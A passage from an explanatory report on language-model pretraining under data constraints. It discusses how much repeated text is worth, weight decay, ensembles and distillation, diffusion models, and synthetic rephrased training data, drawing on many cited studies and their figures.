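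Those borrowed constants explain only 71 percent of the variation among the 29 single-epoch runs, where repetition plays no part. Constants fitted to those runs explain 99 percent. The discount on excess parameters had compensated for the poor baseline. With the borrowed constants, excess parameters lose value quickly, and their equivalent of R* is 5.3. With the refitted constants, it rises to about 3,300, which is effectively no discount, and the effective-data formula then also favors larger models and fewer epochs.

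The 6.3-billion-parameter model did beat the 8.7-billion one, and refitting cannot change those measured losses, but the test does not clearly separate the two views. Under the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the single-epoch runs in this data, the smaller model would be about 0.005 nats ahead even if every repeated token counted as new, because the larger model was too large for its compute budget. That accounts for less than a third of the measured gap of 0.017 nats.

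### Text per parameter

How many epochs a model can train for without much harm depends heavily on how much unique text it has per parameter. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each with the same model trained on new text. The extra loss from repetition rose almost in proportion to R·N/U, which also appears in the simple overfitting penalty. Of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended up worse, a result that no effective-data formula can represent.

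They also measured the value of repeated text directly, by finding how much new text would have given the same loss. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new ones. When models processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs, so overtrained models can repeat their text more often.

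When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near 4 for all models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A developer who has run out of text is in the first situation, because they have no more text to give a larger model.

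Under their fitted law, when compute grows but the amount of text is fixed, it is best at first to increase model size and epochs together, at about equal rates. With 500 million tokens of text, this stops helping at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues' advice to cut epochs is compatible with this result because it applies to larger models beyond that point, outside the main set of experiments.

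Showing a model each portion of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised its loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, more than most of the other effects in the study. Heavy repetition also did more harm with code than with books.

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, give a theoretical reason why dataset size matters. They define the effective reuse rate as the factor by which a dataset would have to grow for one pass over it to match K epochs on the original. In the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, this factor depends only on the number of epochs. Yan and colleagues check whether this holds in linear regression, a far simpler learning problem than language modeling, where they can calculate the error precisely enough to tell.

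In the basic case, the error after one pass over n examples is proportional to (log n)/n. Further passes reduce the error because the learner has not yet extracted everything the examples contain. However, noise in the finite sample keeps the error from falling below a floor proportional to 1/n, no matter how many passes are made. Repetition can therefore reduce the error by at most a factor proportional to log n, which grows with the dataset. When some features are common and others very rare, as words are in text, this limit can grow faster, as a power of n.

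These results assume a constant learning rate. Gradually lowering the rate, as is usual, removes much of the error in the first pass. Yan and colleagues note that, in their basic case, the gain from repetition then has a limit that does not grow with the dataset. They also tested a language model with 300 million parameters on datasets of 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens, again at a constant rate. Repeated text fell clearly behind new text between about four and six epochs, later for the larger datasets. Because the model stayed the same size, the larger datasets also gave it more unique text per parameter, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of dataset size.

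### When only part of the text repeats

Developers rarely repeat all documents equally. Some documents still appear hundreds of times after deduplication, while most appear once. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, studied this case by drawing 90 percent of the training tokens from documents used once and 10 percent from a small pool of repeated documents. They kept these shares fixed and varied the size of the pool, which changed how often each document in it appeared.

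Repetition did the most harm when the pool of repeated text was of intermediate size. For a model with 34 million parameters, the loss peaked when about 50,000 tokens appeared about 1,400 times each. For a model with 344 million parameters, it peaked when about 4.5 million tokens appeared 155 times each. At that peak, the larger model did no better than a model trained without repetition on 67 percent of the compute. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, they would have wasted close to 10 percent of the compute, so the repetition must also have damaged what the model learned from the rest of the data. The 67 percent figure depends on a curve fitted to six runs, but the peak appeared at every model size.

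Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a linear regression given only some of the features that determine the answer. Any sample contains coincidences between the included features and the missing ones. These tend to average out across independent examples, but copies of one example all carry the same coincidence, so the learner fits it as if many independent examples supported it. A tiny pool of repeated examples does limited damage because the learner can memorize it without disturbing much else, and a large pool contains few copies of each example. A pool of intermediate size does more damage because it is big enough to occupy much of the model's capacity and its examples repeat often enough to distort what the model learns.

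The number of repeats that did the most harm fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. Extending that trend gives a count of one at around 60 billion parameters, which makes no sense as a prediction of harm from repetition, because text seen once is not repeated. The researchers took the trend only as a sign that the capacity to memorize grows quickly with model size.

Deliberately repeating a scarce source looks more promising. Developers often want a model to learn from a small body of text, such as a less common language or a technical field, and mix it with plentiful web text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, made more than 2,000 training runs of this kind, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In their main experiments, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with English. Loss on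 German was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 repeats, because the English text kept providing new material and limited overfitting. This figure isn't comparable with the four epochs of Muennighoff and colleagues, because it is the number of repeats that makes the best use of scarce text, and the twentieth pass may still be less useful than new German text.

They also found that including lower-quality pages can work better than repeating the best ones. After 30 billion training tokens, a model that repeated the top 1 percent of web pages by quality had a loss of 2.80 on high-quality text, compared with 2.33 for one that used the top 10 percent. Rewriting scarce text with a model is another alternative to repeating it.

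Studies of mixtures disagree about whether larger models should repeat scarce text more or less, apparently for the same reason that studies of whole datasets disagree. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) held the scarce source at 100 million tokens. On mathematical text, 16 passes beat 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. For a model with 520 million, 8 passes beat 16 by about 0.5 nats and used half as many tokens. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead increased the training data in proportion to model size, and the best repeat count rose slightly as models grew.

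This makes small trial runs unreliable unless they repeat data as often as the planned run. A trial one-sixteenth as long goes through the scarce source one-sixteenth as many times, so the source looks more useful than it will be in the full run. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) found that the best share of web text estimated from such a trial was off by 85 percentage points for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. When they shrank the scarce source by the same factor, so that each document appeared as often as in the full run, the error fell to 10 points.

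### The distance to frontier training

The experiments are far smaller than the training runs they might inform. Training each of the two models that tested Muennighoff and colleagues' advice took 9.3 × 10^21 operations, less than 1/400,000 of the 4 × 10^27 that Nesov calculated for a leading run in 2026. The test of the overfitting penalty used 1/200,000,000 of Nesov's figure. The main comparisons used at most 178 billion unique tokens, while developers now train on tens of trillions.

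Nesov projects a run of 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, with about 6 trillion active parameters. The estimated benefit of the repetition depends on the formula and coefficient used. The effective-data formula treats the 14 passes as equivalent to 980 trillion new tokens. If repeated tokens counted as new, the 13 extra passes would lower the loss by about 0.013 nats, based on the Chinchilla constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs. The simple overfitting penalty would raise the loss by 0.018 nats with the coefficient from Lovelace and colleagues' own runs, so the repetition would do more harm than good. With the coefficient they obtained from Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, about one-eighth as large, the penalty would be only 0.002 nats and the repetition would be worthwhile.

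The two coefficients come from different training setups, and there is no strong reason to think either applies to a model a thousand times larger. Both come from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, it is unclear whether the penalty should depend on the active parameters or on the much larger total, although Li and colleagues cite evidence that these models benefit from more epochs than dense ones.

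## Spending more compute to learn more from a fixed set of text

Extra passes over the same text stop helping once a model starts to overfit, so a developer with compute to spare needs another way to use it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford University studied how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They presented their paper, *Pre-training under infinite compute*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

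The experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. The standard recipe was to enlarge the model and repeat the text, using the best learning rate and number of epochs for each size. This soon stopped lowering the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was about 3.75.

### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it the same way, so patterns that recur across many documents tend to survive and details of single documents tend to fade. The fraction removed at each step is the learning rate times a coefficient, which developers usually set to 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.001, each step removes 0.01 percent of a parameter's value. Kim and colleagues found that the best coefficient for their two largest models was 3.2,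 about 30 times the usual value.

With weight decay, learning rate and epochs tuned together, loss fell steadily as models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The largest was 140 times the size that the Chinchilla rule recommends for this much text. The losses fit the curve

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The curve gives 3.47 at 1.4 billion parameters, so even an infinitely large model would improve on the largest one by only 0.04.

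Strong weight decay reduces the harm from repeating training data, but when Lovelace and colleagues used it in single-epoch training, it raised the loss at every compute budget.

### Judging a method by its asymptote

Researchers usually compare training methods at equal compute. Kim and colleagues instead compare the methods' asymptotes, the losses they approach as model size or another input grows without limit. If text is fixed and compute keeps growing, the method with the lower asymptote eventually reaches a lower loss, even if its loss is higher at first. The method with strong weight decay has an asymptote of 3.43.

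This measure is limited because nobody can train an infinitely large model. The asymptote is estimated from a curve through four points, and it doesn't show how much compute a developer would need to get close to it. The estimate varied by at most 0.02 across three sets of runs with different random seeds. That check accounts for chance variation between runs, but the true curve could still have a different shape for models larger than those tested.

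### Averaging several models

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. Kim and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training text, then averaged the scores that the models gave to each possible next token. As they added models, the gap between the ensemble's loss and its limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of models. For models with 300 million parameters, that limit was 3.34. An ensemble of three such models had a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size.

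One explanation, from earlier theory, is that text often contains several clues to the next token. A single model tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained models learn to use different ones. This would explain why a large ensemble works best when its members are slightly overfitted. Training each member for more epochs with less weight decay lowered the limit from 3.34 to 3.27, even though it made each model worse on its own.

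Increasing both the number of models and the size of each gave an estimated limit of 3.17.

To express this as data efficiency, Kim and colleagues measured the standard recipe's best loss at 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and drew a curve through the results. According to the curve, the standard recipe would need about 1.03 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.17, or 5.17 times the 200 million that the combined method used.

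| Method, with 200 million tokens | Estimated limit of the loss | Data efficiency at that limit | Data efficiency of the best model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | None; best loss 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The 3.75 in the last column comes from an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, with no extrapolation to infinite models. (The standard recipe's loss is also 3.75, by coincidence.) Most of the gain was therefore achieved at this scale, and the increase from 3.75 to 5.17 is a forecast.

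### Fitting the gain into one small model

Every member of an ensemble runs for each token, so using an ensemble of eight takes eight times as much compute as using one member. Distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", can avoid this. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without any prompt, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model from scratch on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens.

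The best single model of the student's size had reached a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble reached 3.32. The student is one-eighth the size of the ensemble and reached 3.36, which keeps 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. The developer still has to train the ensemble, but only once.

More surprisingly, a single 300-million-parameter teacher also produced a student of the same size with a lower loss than its own, about 3.43, even though the teacher was trained only on the original text. One theory is that the student combines what it learns from the teacher with what it would have learned by itself, which makes it a kind of two-model ensemble.

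In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) build ensembles with less compute by saving many models from the same training run. They repeatedly raise the learning rate to push the model away from its current solution, then lower it so that the model settles into a new one. They save a copy each time, and each later copy also learns from the one before. Finally, they choose each copy's weight in the ensemble by testing combinations on held-out text.

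With 100 million tokens and a 1.8-billion-parameter model, this method needed 56 total epochs of training to match an ensemble of eight separate models, which took 256. Further training brought diminishing returns. Its best loss, 2.987 after 960 epochs, was only 0.016 lower than its loss after 256. Mandal and colleagues put its data efficiency at 12.9, against about 10 for the ordinary ensemble. These figures are not comparable with the 5.17 above because they use a different baseline.

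### Models that learn by filling in blanks

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in blanks instead. For each training passage, the training program picks a random masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and hides about that share of the tokens. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To write text, the model starts with a fully masked passage and fills it in over several steps.

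The masks change each time the model trains on a passage. A passage of L tokens has 2^L possible masked versions, while an autoregressive model always trains on the same L prefixes. Repeated text should therefore stay useful for longer with masking.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 diffusion models with 100 autoregressive models, trained on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. The diffusion models learned more slowly at first. On 100 million tokens, their loss after one epoch was 10.65, compared with 7.07 for the autoregressive models. But the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs and then overfitted, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting.

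Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, reported the same crossover with more text. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total, of which 0.5 billion to 96 billion were unique. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as an autoregressive one with 1.5 billion. The autoregressive model stayed ahead when unique text was plentiful. In their largest test, a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, made about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of mostly Python code, and the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on coding benchmarks.

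Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need more than 100 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach their best performance. Generating text also takes 16 to 4,700 times as many operations, depending on the text's length, if the diffusion model uses one step per token. Many of these operations can run in parallel, so the difference in speed is smaller.

The two groups' results also imply very different crossover points. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a rule for the compute at which diffusion catches up:

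C ≈ 192 × U^2.174

With U at 10 billion unique tokens, the rule gives a crossover at about 10^24 operations. Ni and colleagues' coding models crossed over within training runs of about 1.5 × 10^22 operations. Part of the difference may arise because the rule is based on loss, while the coding models were compared on benchmarks.

Researchers disagree about which part of the diffusion method helps. Ni and colleagues hid 10 percent of an autoregressive model's input tokens, which helped but left it well behind diffusion. Prabhudesai and colleagues got no benefit from a similar change, and their autoregressive models came close to diffusion only when trained on 16 different orderings of the tokens. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), however, a model that received diffusion-style masked inputs but kept the autoregressive training loss performed almost identically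 to a full diffusion model, which suggests that the masking itself helps.

### A fairer comparison with diffusion

Both papers that reported a crossover used the customary weight decay of 0.1. Xu and colleagues suspected that this had handicapped the autoregressive models, and repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with strong weight decay for both kinds. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters:

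| Model | Weight decay of 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 0.28 lower than the autoregressive model's. The two were about level with strong weight decay, including at 140 million and 664 million parameters. The remaining gap of 0.06 in the autoregressive model's favor doesn't show that it is better, because a diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper bound on its true loss. The diffusion model also used a weight decay chosen for the autoregressive model and might improve with its own tuning.

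Since an autoregressive model takes far less compute to train and run, a tie removes most of the reason to choose diffusion when text is scarce. But the tie was in loss on a small amount of text, and Ni and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from benchmarks. They also found that an overfitted model can keep improving on multiple-choice questions while its loss rises. The loss rises because the model becomes overconfident, but the gap between the scores it gives to right and wrong answers keeps widening. Someone would have to repeat the 10-billion-token coding test with strong weight decay to find out whether diffusion's advantage there also disappears.

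Xu and colleagues then borrowed the masking for autoregressive training. In their masked-input regularization, the model predicts the next tokens in each passage twice, once from the clean text and once from a copy with some tokens hidden, and training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses. This takes more compute per training step, but the finished model has the same form and runs just as fast. When added to strong weight decay, the method lowered the loss at all five model sizes tested, by 0.006 for the smallest (72 million parameters) and 0.03 for the largest (1.4 billion). Much of the clearest benefit was on common tokens, such as "and" or a closing parenthesis, that followed confusing text such as rare names or a mixture of scripts.

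They estimate that the method is worth about 1.3 times as much unique text. This figure compares the estimated loss limits of infinitely large models. On their baseline curve, it corresponds to a loss reduction of about 0.08 nats, but the largest reduction in the runs on 100 million tokens was 0.03. Benchmark results were mixed. The largest improvement was on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where the model's score rose from 45 to 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

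### Why model size and data interact

To estimate data efficiency, Xu and colleagues needed a law for models trained with many passes over a small amount of text. The Chinchilla law has separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, so it predicts that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. In their runs, however, the benefit of going from 100 million to 400 million tokens grew with model size. A small model gains little from the larger collection because it lacks the capacity to learn everything in the smaller one, while a large model has spare capacity and is limited mainly by the amount of text.

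Their alternative, called SoftQ, is

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The law adds the shortage of parameters and the shortage of text inside the brackets and raises the sum to a power. When one shortage is much larger, it makes up most of the sum, so reducing the smaller one hardly changes the loss. The constant ρ controls how sharply the law switches from one limit to the other.

SoftQ has five constants, as many as the Chinchilla law, but fits much better. When Xu and colleagues fitted both laws to runs with up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the losses at 400 million, the typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ and 0.031 for Chinchilla. SoftQ also fitted the runs published by Kim and colleagues better.

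### From millions of tokens to trillions

Kim and colleagues found a more than fivefold gain in data efficiency at each of the four amounts of text they tested, up to 1.6 billion tokens, and they expect the gain to persist with more text. For each method, they fitted a curve of the form E + A/D^α to the best achievable losses, where D is the amount of text. The exponents α were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the values of E were between 1.89 and 1.96. If two methods have the same E and α, the amounts of text they need to reach a given loss differ by the same factor at every scale.

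The data cannot establish this for trillions of tokens. If E is 1.92 and α is 0.235 for both methods, the gap between the standard recipe and the combined method shrinks from 0.58 nats at 200 million tokens to 0.04 at 15 trillion. The fitted values of E differ by up to 0.07, which is more than the gap at 15 trillion tokens. Each curve's three constants are also fitted to only four points, and for the combined method those points are themselves extrapolated limits.

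The choice of scaling law adds a much larger uncertainty. For an infinitely large model trained on 15 trillion unique tokens, SoftQ predicts a loss of about 0.98 nats, while Kim and colleagues' curves imply about 2.0. This difference is far larger than any gain these methods might bring. SoftQ's prediction is also well below the 1.7 to 1.9 nats of unavoidable loss in most fits of the Chinchilla law.

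*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) provides evidence against a constant gain. Its experiments used more text than the other studies, up to 30 billion fresh tokens, but its models had at most 600 million parameters. The researchers measured the most that unlimited repetition could add, as a multiple of the original text, and found that this ceiling falls as models grow and as text per parameter increases. Their fitted formula gives a ceiling of about 22 for Kim and colleagues' setup of 1.4 billion parameters and 200 million tokens. For 750 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it gives about 0.2, meaning that endless repetition would help no more than adding about 20 percent more text.

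That is also a large extrapolation, and its exponents are uncertain. It conflicts with the theory of Yan and colleagues, in which larger datasets tolerate more repetition. It also covers only repetition, so ensembling could still help. Even so, it is a reason not to assume a fixed multiple such as 5.17.

Compute is a more immediate obstacle. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble had five models, each with seven parameters per token of text. If each model trained for 16 epochs, as their tuning rule implies, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, 11,000 times as many as a compute-optimal run on the same text.

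In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) worked out when an ensemble is the best use of limited compute. They trained on 25 million to 400 million tokens and fitted a scaling law that covers model size, epochs and the number of models. Training two or more models beats training one only when compute exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9 operations. Below that, it is better to train a single larger model or train for more epochs.

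The table applies these results to 15 trillion tokens and compares them with Nesov's figure of 4 × 10^27 operations for a leading run in 2026.

| Condition, with 15 trillion unique tokens | Operations | Multiple of the 2026 run |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more models beat one (Baron and colleagues) | 1.5 × 10^29 | 40 |
| Five-model ensemble in the proportions of Kim and colleagues | 8 × 10^29 | 190 |
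| Diffusion overtakes weakly regularized autoregressive models (Prabhudesai and colleagues) | 8 × 10^30 | 2,100 |

The exact numbers are unreliable because they extrapolate trends to tens of thousands of times more text. But frontier developers still appear to have too much text, relative to their compute, to benefit from ensembles or diffusion. Under Baron and colleagues' rule, a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations would benefit from a second model only if it had fewer than about 2 trillion unique tokens.

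Better settings for a single model do not require that much compute. Baron and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens to compare their approach with a recipe based on that of Lovelace and colleagues, which used the same weight decay for all models. With the earlier recipe, loss fell to 3.35 after about 10^19 operations and then rose. Baron and colleagues adjusted weight decay and learning rate for each run and used ensembling, which brought the loss to 3.27 with the same compute and below 3.20 with ten times as much.

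Their results also show that the best weight decay rises with model size and the number of epochs but falls as the amount of text grows, so developers cannot just copy a value 30 times the usual one. If the model and text grow together, the best value is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of text.

These methods are more practical where a particular kind of text is scarce. For 10 billion tokens of a minor language or a technical subject, Baron and colleagues' threshold is only about 10^23 operations. Kim and colleagues similarly took Llama 3.2 3B, an existing model from Meta, and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens.

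They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but part of it came from better settings. Updating the model after smaller batches of text raised the average from 30.6 to 34.5 percent without ensembling or repetition. The model that used all 73 billion tokens kept the original settings and might also have improved with better ones.

### The comparison with human learning

People learn from far less language than models do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the age of 20, or roughly 300 million tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times more. If a brain can learn to converse, reason and do skilled work from so little language, the amount of text cannot be a fundamental limit on those abilities, and much better learning methods must be possible.

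People also learn by seeing, hearing and touching things and by acting on the world, and evolution has shaped their brains in advance. These are the usual objections to comparing people with language models, but they don't fully explain why people need so much less text. People who are blind from birth learn language and reason well, so the enormous stream of visual data cannot be essential. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, too little to store much of what people know, although it could hold a very good learning procedure. That possibility supports the case for better methods but doesn't help researchers find them.

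The comparison with people is weaker for knowledge than for skill. A frontier model can answer questions about thousands of subjects that a given person has never studied. No learning method can recover an arbitrary fact, such as the date of an obscure treaty, from text that doesn't contain it. A model that learned as efficiently as a person might therefore reason well after 300 million tokens but still need trillions to match the breadth of current models' knowledge.

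Experiments in this area train models on about as much text as a person encounters, but the models fall far short of human ability. Mandal and colleagues' best ensemble, trained on 100 million tokens, answered 49 percent of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of simple multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25 percent. Weight decay, ensembling and distillation have raised data efficiency by a factor of roughly 4 to 13, depending on the baseline. Human learning suggests that a far larger gain is possible for some abilities, but it is not evidence that using more compute on these methods would produce that gain.

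## Training on text written by models

A developer with spare compute can also use it to generate synthetic data, usually by having a language model rewrite human-written documents and mixing the new versions with the originals. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using or benefiting from rewritten text. How much this eases the data shortage depends on where the content of the new text comes from.

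### How models produce training text

In rephrasing, a developer gives a real document to a language model, called the generator, with an instruction such as "rewrite this as an encyclopedia article," and adds the output to the training set. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares instructions, generators and sources, and uses the best combination to build FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion synthetic tokens. FinePhrase contains documents rewritten as mathematical explanations, lists of common questions, tables and tutorials. The invented example below rewrites a passage from a personal blog in each of these forms and in an encyclopedia style.

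| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | camped at 3000 m and the pasta took FOREVER. turns out water boils at like 90 degrees up there not 100, less air pressure |
| Encyclopedia | At an altitude of 3,000 meters, water boils at about 90°C instead of 100°C because the air pressure is lower. Food takes longer to cook. |
| Common question | Why does pasta cook slowly in the mountains? Lower air pressure makes water boil at a lower temperature, about 90°C at 3,000 meters. |
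| Table | Sea level: 100°C. 3,000 meters: 90°C. |
| Tutorial | When you cook pasta at 3,000 meters, allow extra time. The water will boil at about 90°C and won't get hotter. |
| Mathematical explanation | The boiling point falls by 10°C over 3,000 meters, or about 1°C for every 300 meters. |

The versions contain the same fact, but the model has to predict it from different surrounding words in each. The mathematical version also states a relation that the blog only implies.

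Models that generate training text often add or distort facts. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) asked a 1-billion-parameter generator to turn documents into questions, analyses and similar formats, and only 35 percent of the results were faithful to the source. They then trained the generator with rewards for good writing, faithfulness and producing text that the model in training had not yet learned, and the faithful share rose to 96 percent.

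Other developers start from a list of topics. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, drew keywords from web pages and had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters about them, with definitions, examples and exercises. The public collection Cosmopedia contains 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that a larger model wrote in a similar way. This text draws mainly on what the generator learned in training, so it reproduces the gaps and errors in that knowledge.

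*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a third method, in which a model learns from the relations between documents. The method first searches the training collection for pairs of documents on similar subjects, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. It then takes a model already trained on the collection and trains it further to write the second document of each pair when given the first. Finally, the model receives documents from the whole collection and writes a new, related document for each.

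The model used one real review of San Diego coffeehouses to write an essay about espresso machines and a promotional article comparing the city's coffee with New York's. The article praised Café Lestat's baristas, although the original review said they could not make a good espresso. In the larger of the two experiments, an automated check found factual errors in 8.7 percent of the synthetic documents and 1.8 percent of the real ones.

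### Can a model create information it lacks?

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, express the usual objection to synthetic data through a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be the facts and patterns that a model should learn, D the training text and Z the trained model. If training uses no other source of information about X, then

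I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I(X; Z) measures how much Z reveals about X. Processing the text cannot add to what the text reveals. If each model trains only on the output of the one before, its knowledge of X can stay the same or shrink, but it cannot grow.

According to the theorem, a model can learn no more than its training text contains, but in practice models learn much less. A model may barely learn a fact that appears only once in a large collection. If the next model trains on both the original documents and rewritten versions, it is still limited to what the originals contain, but it can learn more of that than its predecessor did. Li, Sun and Deng conclude that synthetic data helps only if an outside signal enters the process. This follows for a model trained only on another model's output, but not for one also trained on the original documents.

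*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds that the standard measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power. A real learner has limited compute, so transforming data can make a pattern easier to find even when it adds no information in the formal sense.

Synthetic text that restates a fact makes the fact easier to learn but cannot supply facts missing from the source. Text from a stronger model can pass on knowledge from that model's larger training set, which helps a smaller developer catch up but is of little use to whoever already has the strongest model. Checking the text by outside means, such as running a generated program to see whether it works, adds information because it separates correct attempts from incorrect ones.

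Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, isolated the effect of rephrasing by training a model on its own rewrites of documents. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on QuALITY, a reading test about a fixed set of texts. Further training on the original texts raised the model's score by at most 3.5 points. Training on the same number of tokens of its own rephrased versions raised it by 16.6 points, and the score was still improving after hundreds of versions of each text. On a general anatomy exam, however, training on rephrased anatomy textbooks raised the score by only 3.0 points, compared with 1.5 for the original books. Letting the model look up passages during the exam added 12.6 points, so the books contained useful information that the model had not learned from the rephrased versions.

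Kimi K2's developers compared repetition with rephrasing using SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Training on the original text ten times gave 23.8 percent accuracy. Training on one rephrased version ten times gave 27.4 percent, and training once on each of ten rephrased versions gave 28.9 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing the original text with a single rephrased version, and using ten different versions added less.

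### Tests with plentiful human text

Maini and colleagues, who wrote *BeyondWeb*, work for DatologyAI, which sells data-curation services and so has a commercial interest in the results. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens each. A model trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection, averaged 56.6 percent on 14 benchmarks. Models that got 40 percent of their tokens from synthetic text averaged 58.6 percent with Cosmopedia, 61.1 percent with rephrased text from Nvidia and 63.7 percent with DatologyAI's own text. That last model passed the RedPajama model's final score after 23 billion tokens, a 7.7-fold speedup. But DatologyAI rephrased documents from a better-filtered collection, so some of the gain may come from better source text.

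A set of smaller experiments gives a closer comparison. Each trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of human text, used twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of human text, used once | 46.2% |
| Half human text, half model-written continuations of it | 46.2% |
| Half human text, half summaries of it | 46.7% |
| Half human text, half Cosmopedia | 47.1% |
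| Half human text, half rephrased versions of it | 49.2% |
| Half human text, half BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Compared with repeating the text, rephrasing it improved the score by 3.7 points, while an equal amount of new human text improved the score by only 0.7. But the generator, Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and the rephrased text could contain some knowledge from that data. Rephrased text may also resemble benchmark questions more than ordinary web pages do. This probably explains only part of the gain, because raising the share of conversational web pages from under 4 percent to 50 percent improved accuracy by just 0.9 points.

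Larger generators produce better training text only up to a point. In the same experiments, accuracy was 47.3 percent with a 1-billion-parameter generator, 48.8 percent with 3 billion and 49.2 percent with 8 billion. Kang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter generator was no better than one with 8 billion, and sometimes worse. If knowledge transfer were the main cause, the larger generator's extra knowledge should have helped, so this suggests that the rewriting matters more. It doesn't rule out transfer, since even the small generators had been trained on far more text than the models that learned from their output.

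Kang and colleagues ran the largest study of mixing ratios, training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered web text, rephrased text, synthetic textbooks and mixtures of these, and measured loss on a varied collection of human writing. Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on web text. But a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets.

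In a finer search, the best share of encyclopedia-style rephrased text was about 30 percent at every scale tested. For question-and-answer text, it fell from about 50 percent in small runs to 30 percent in larger ones. Textbooks were less useful. Training on textbooks alone gave clearly higher loss than training on web text, and in small runs their best share was often below 5 percent.

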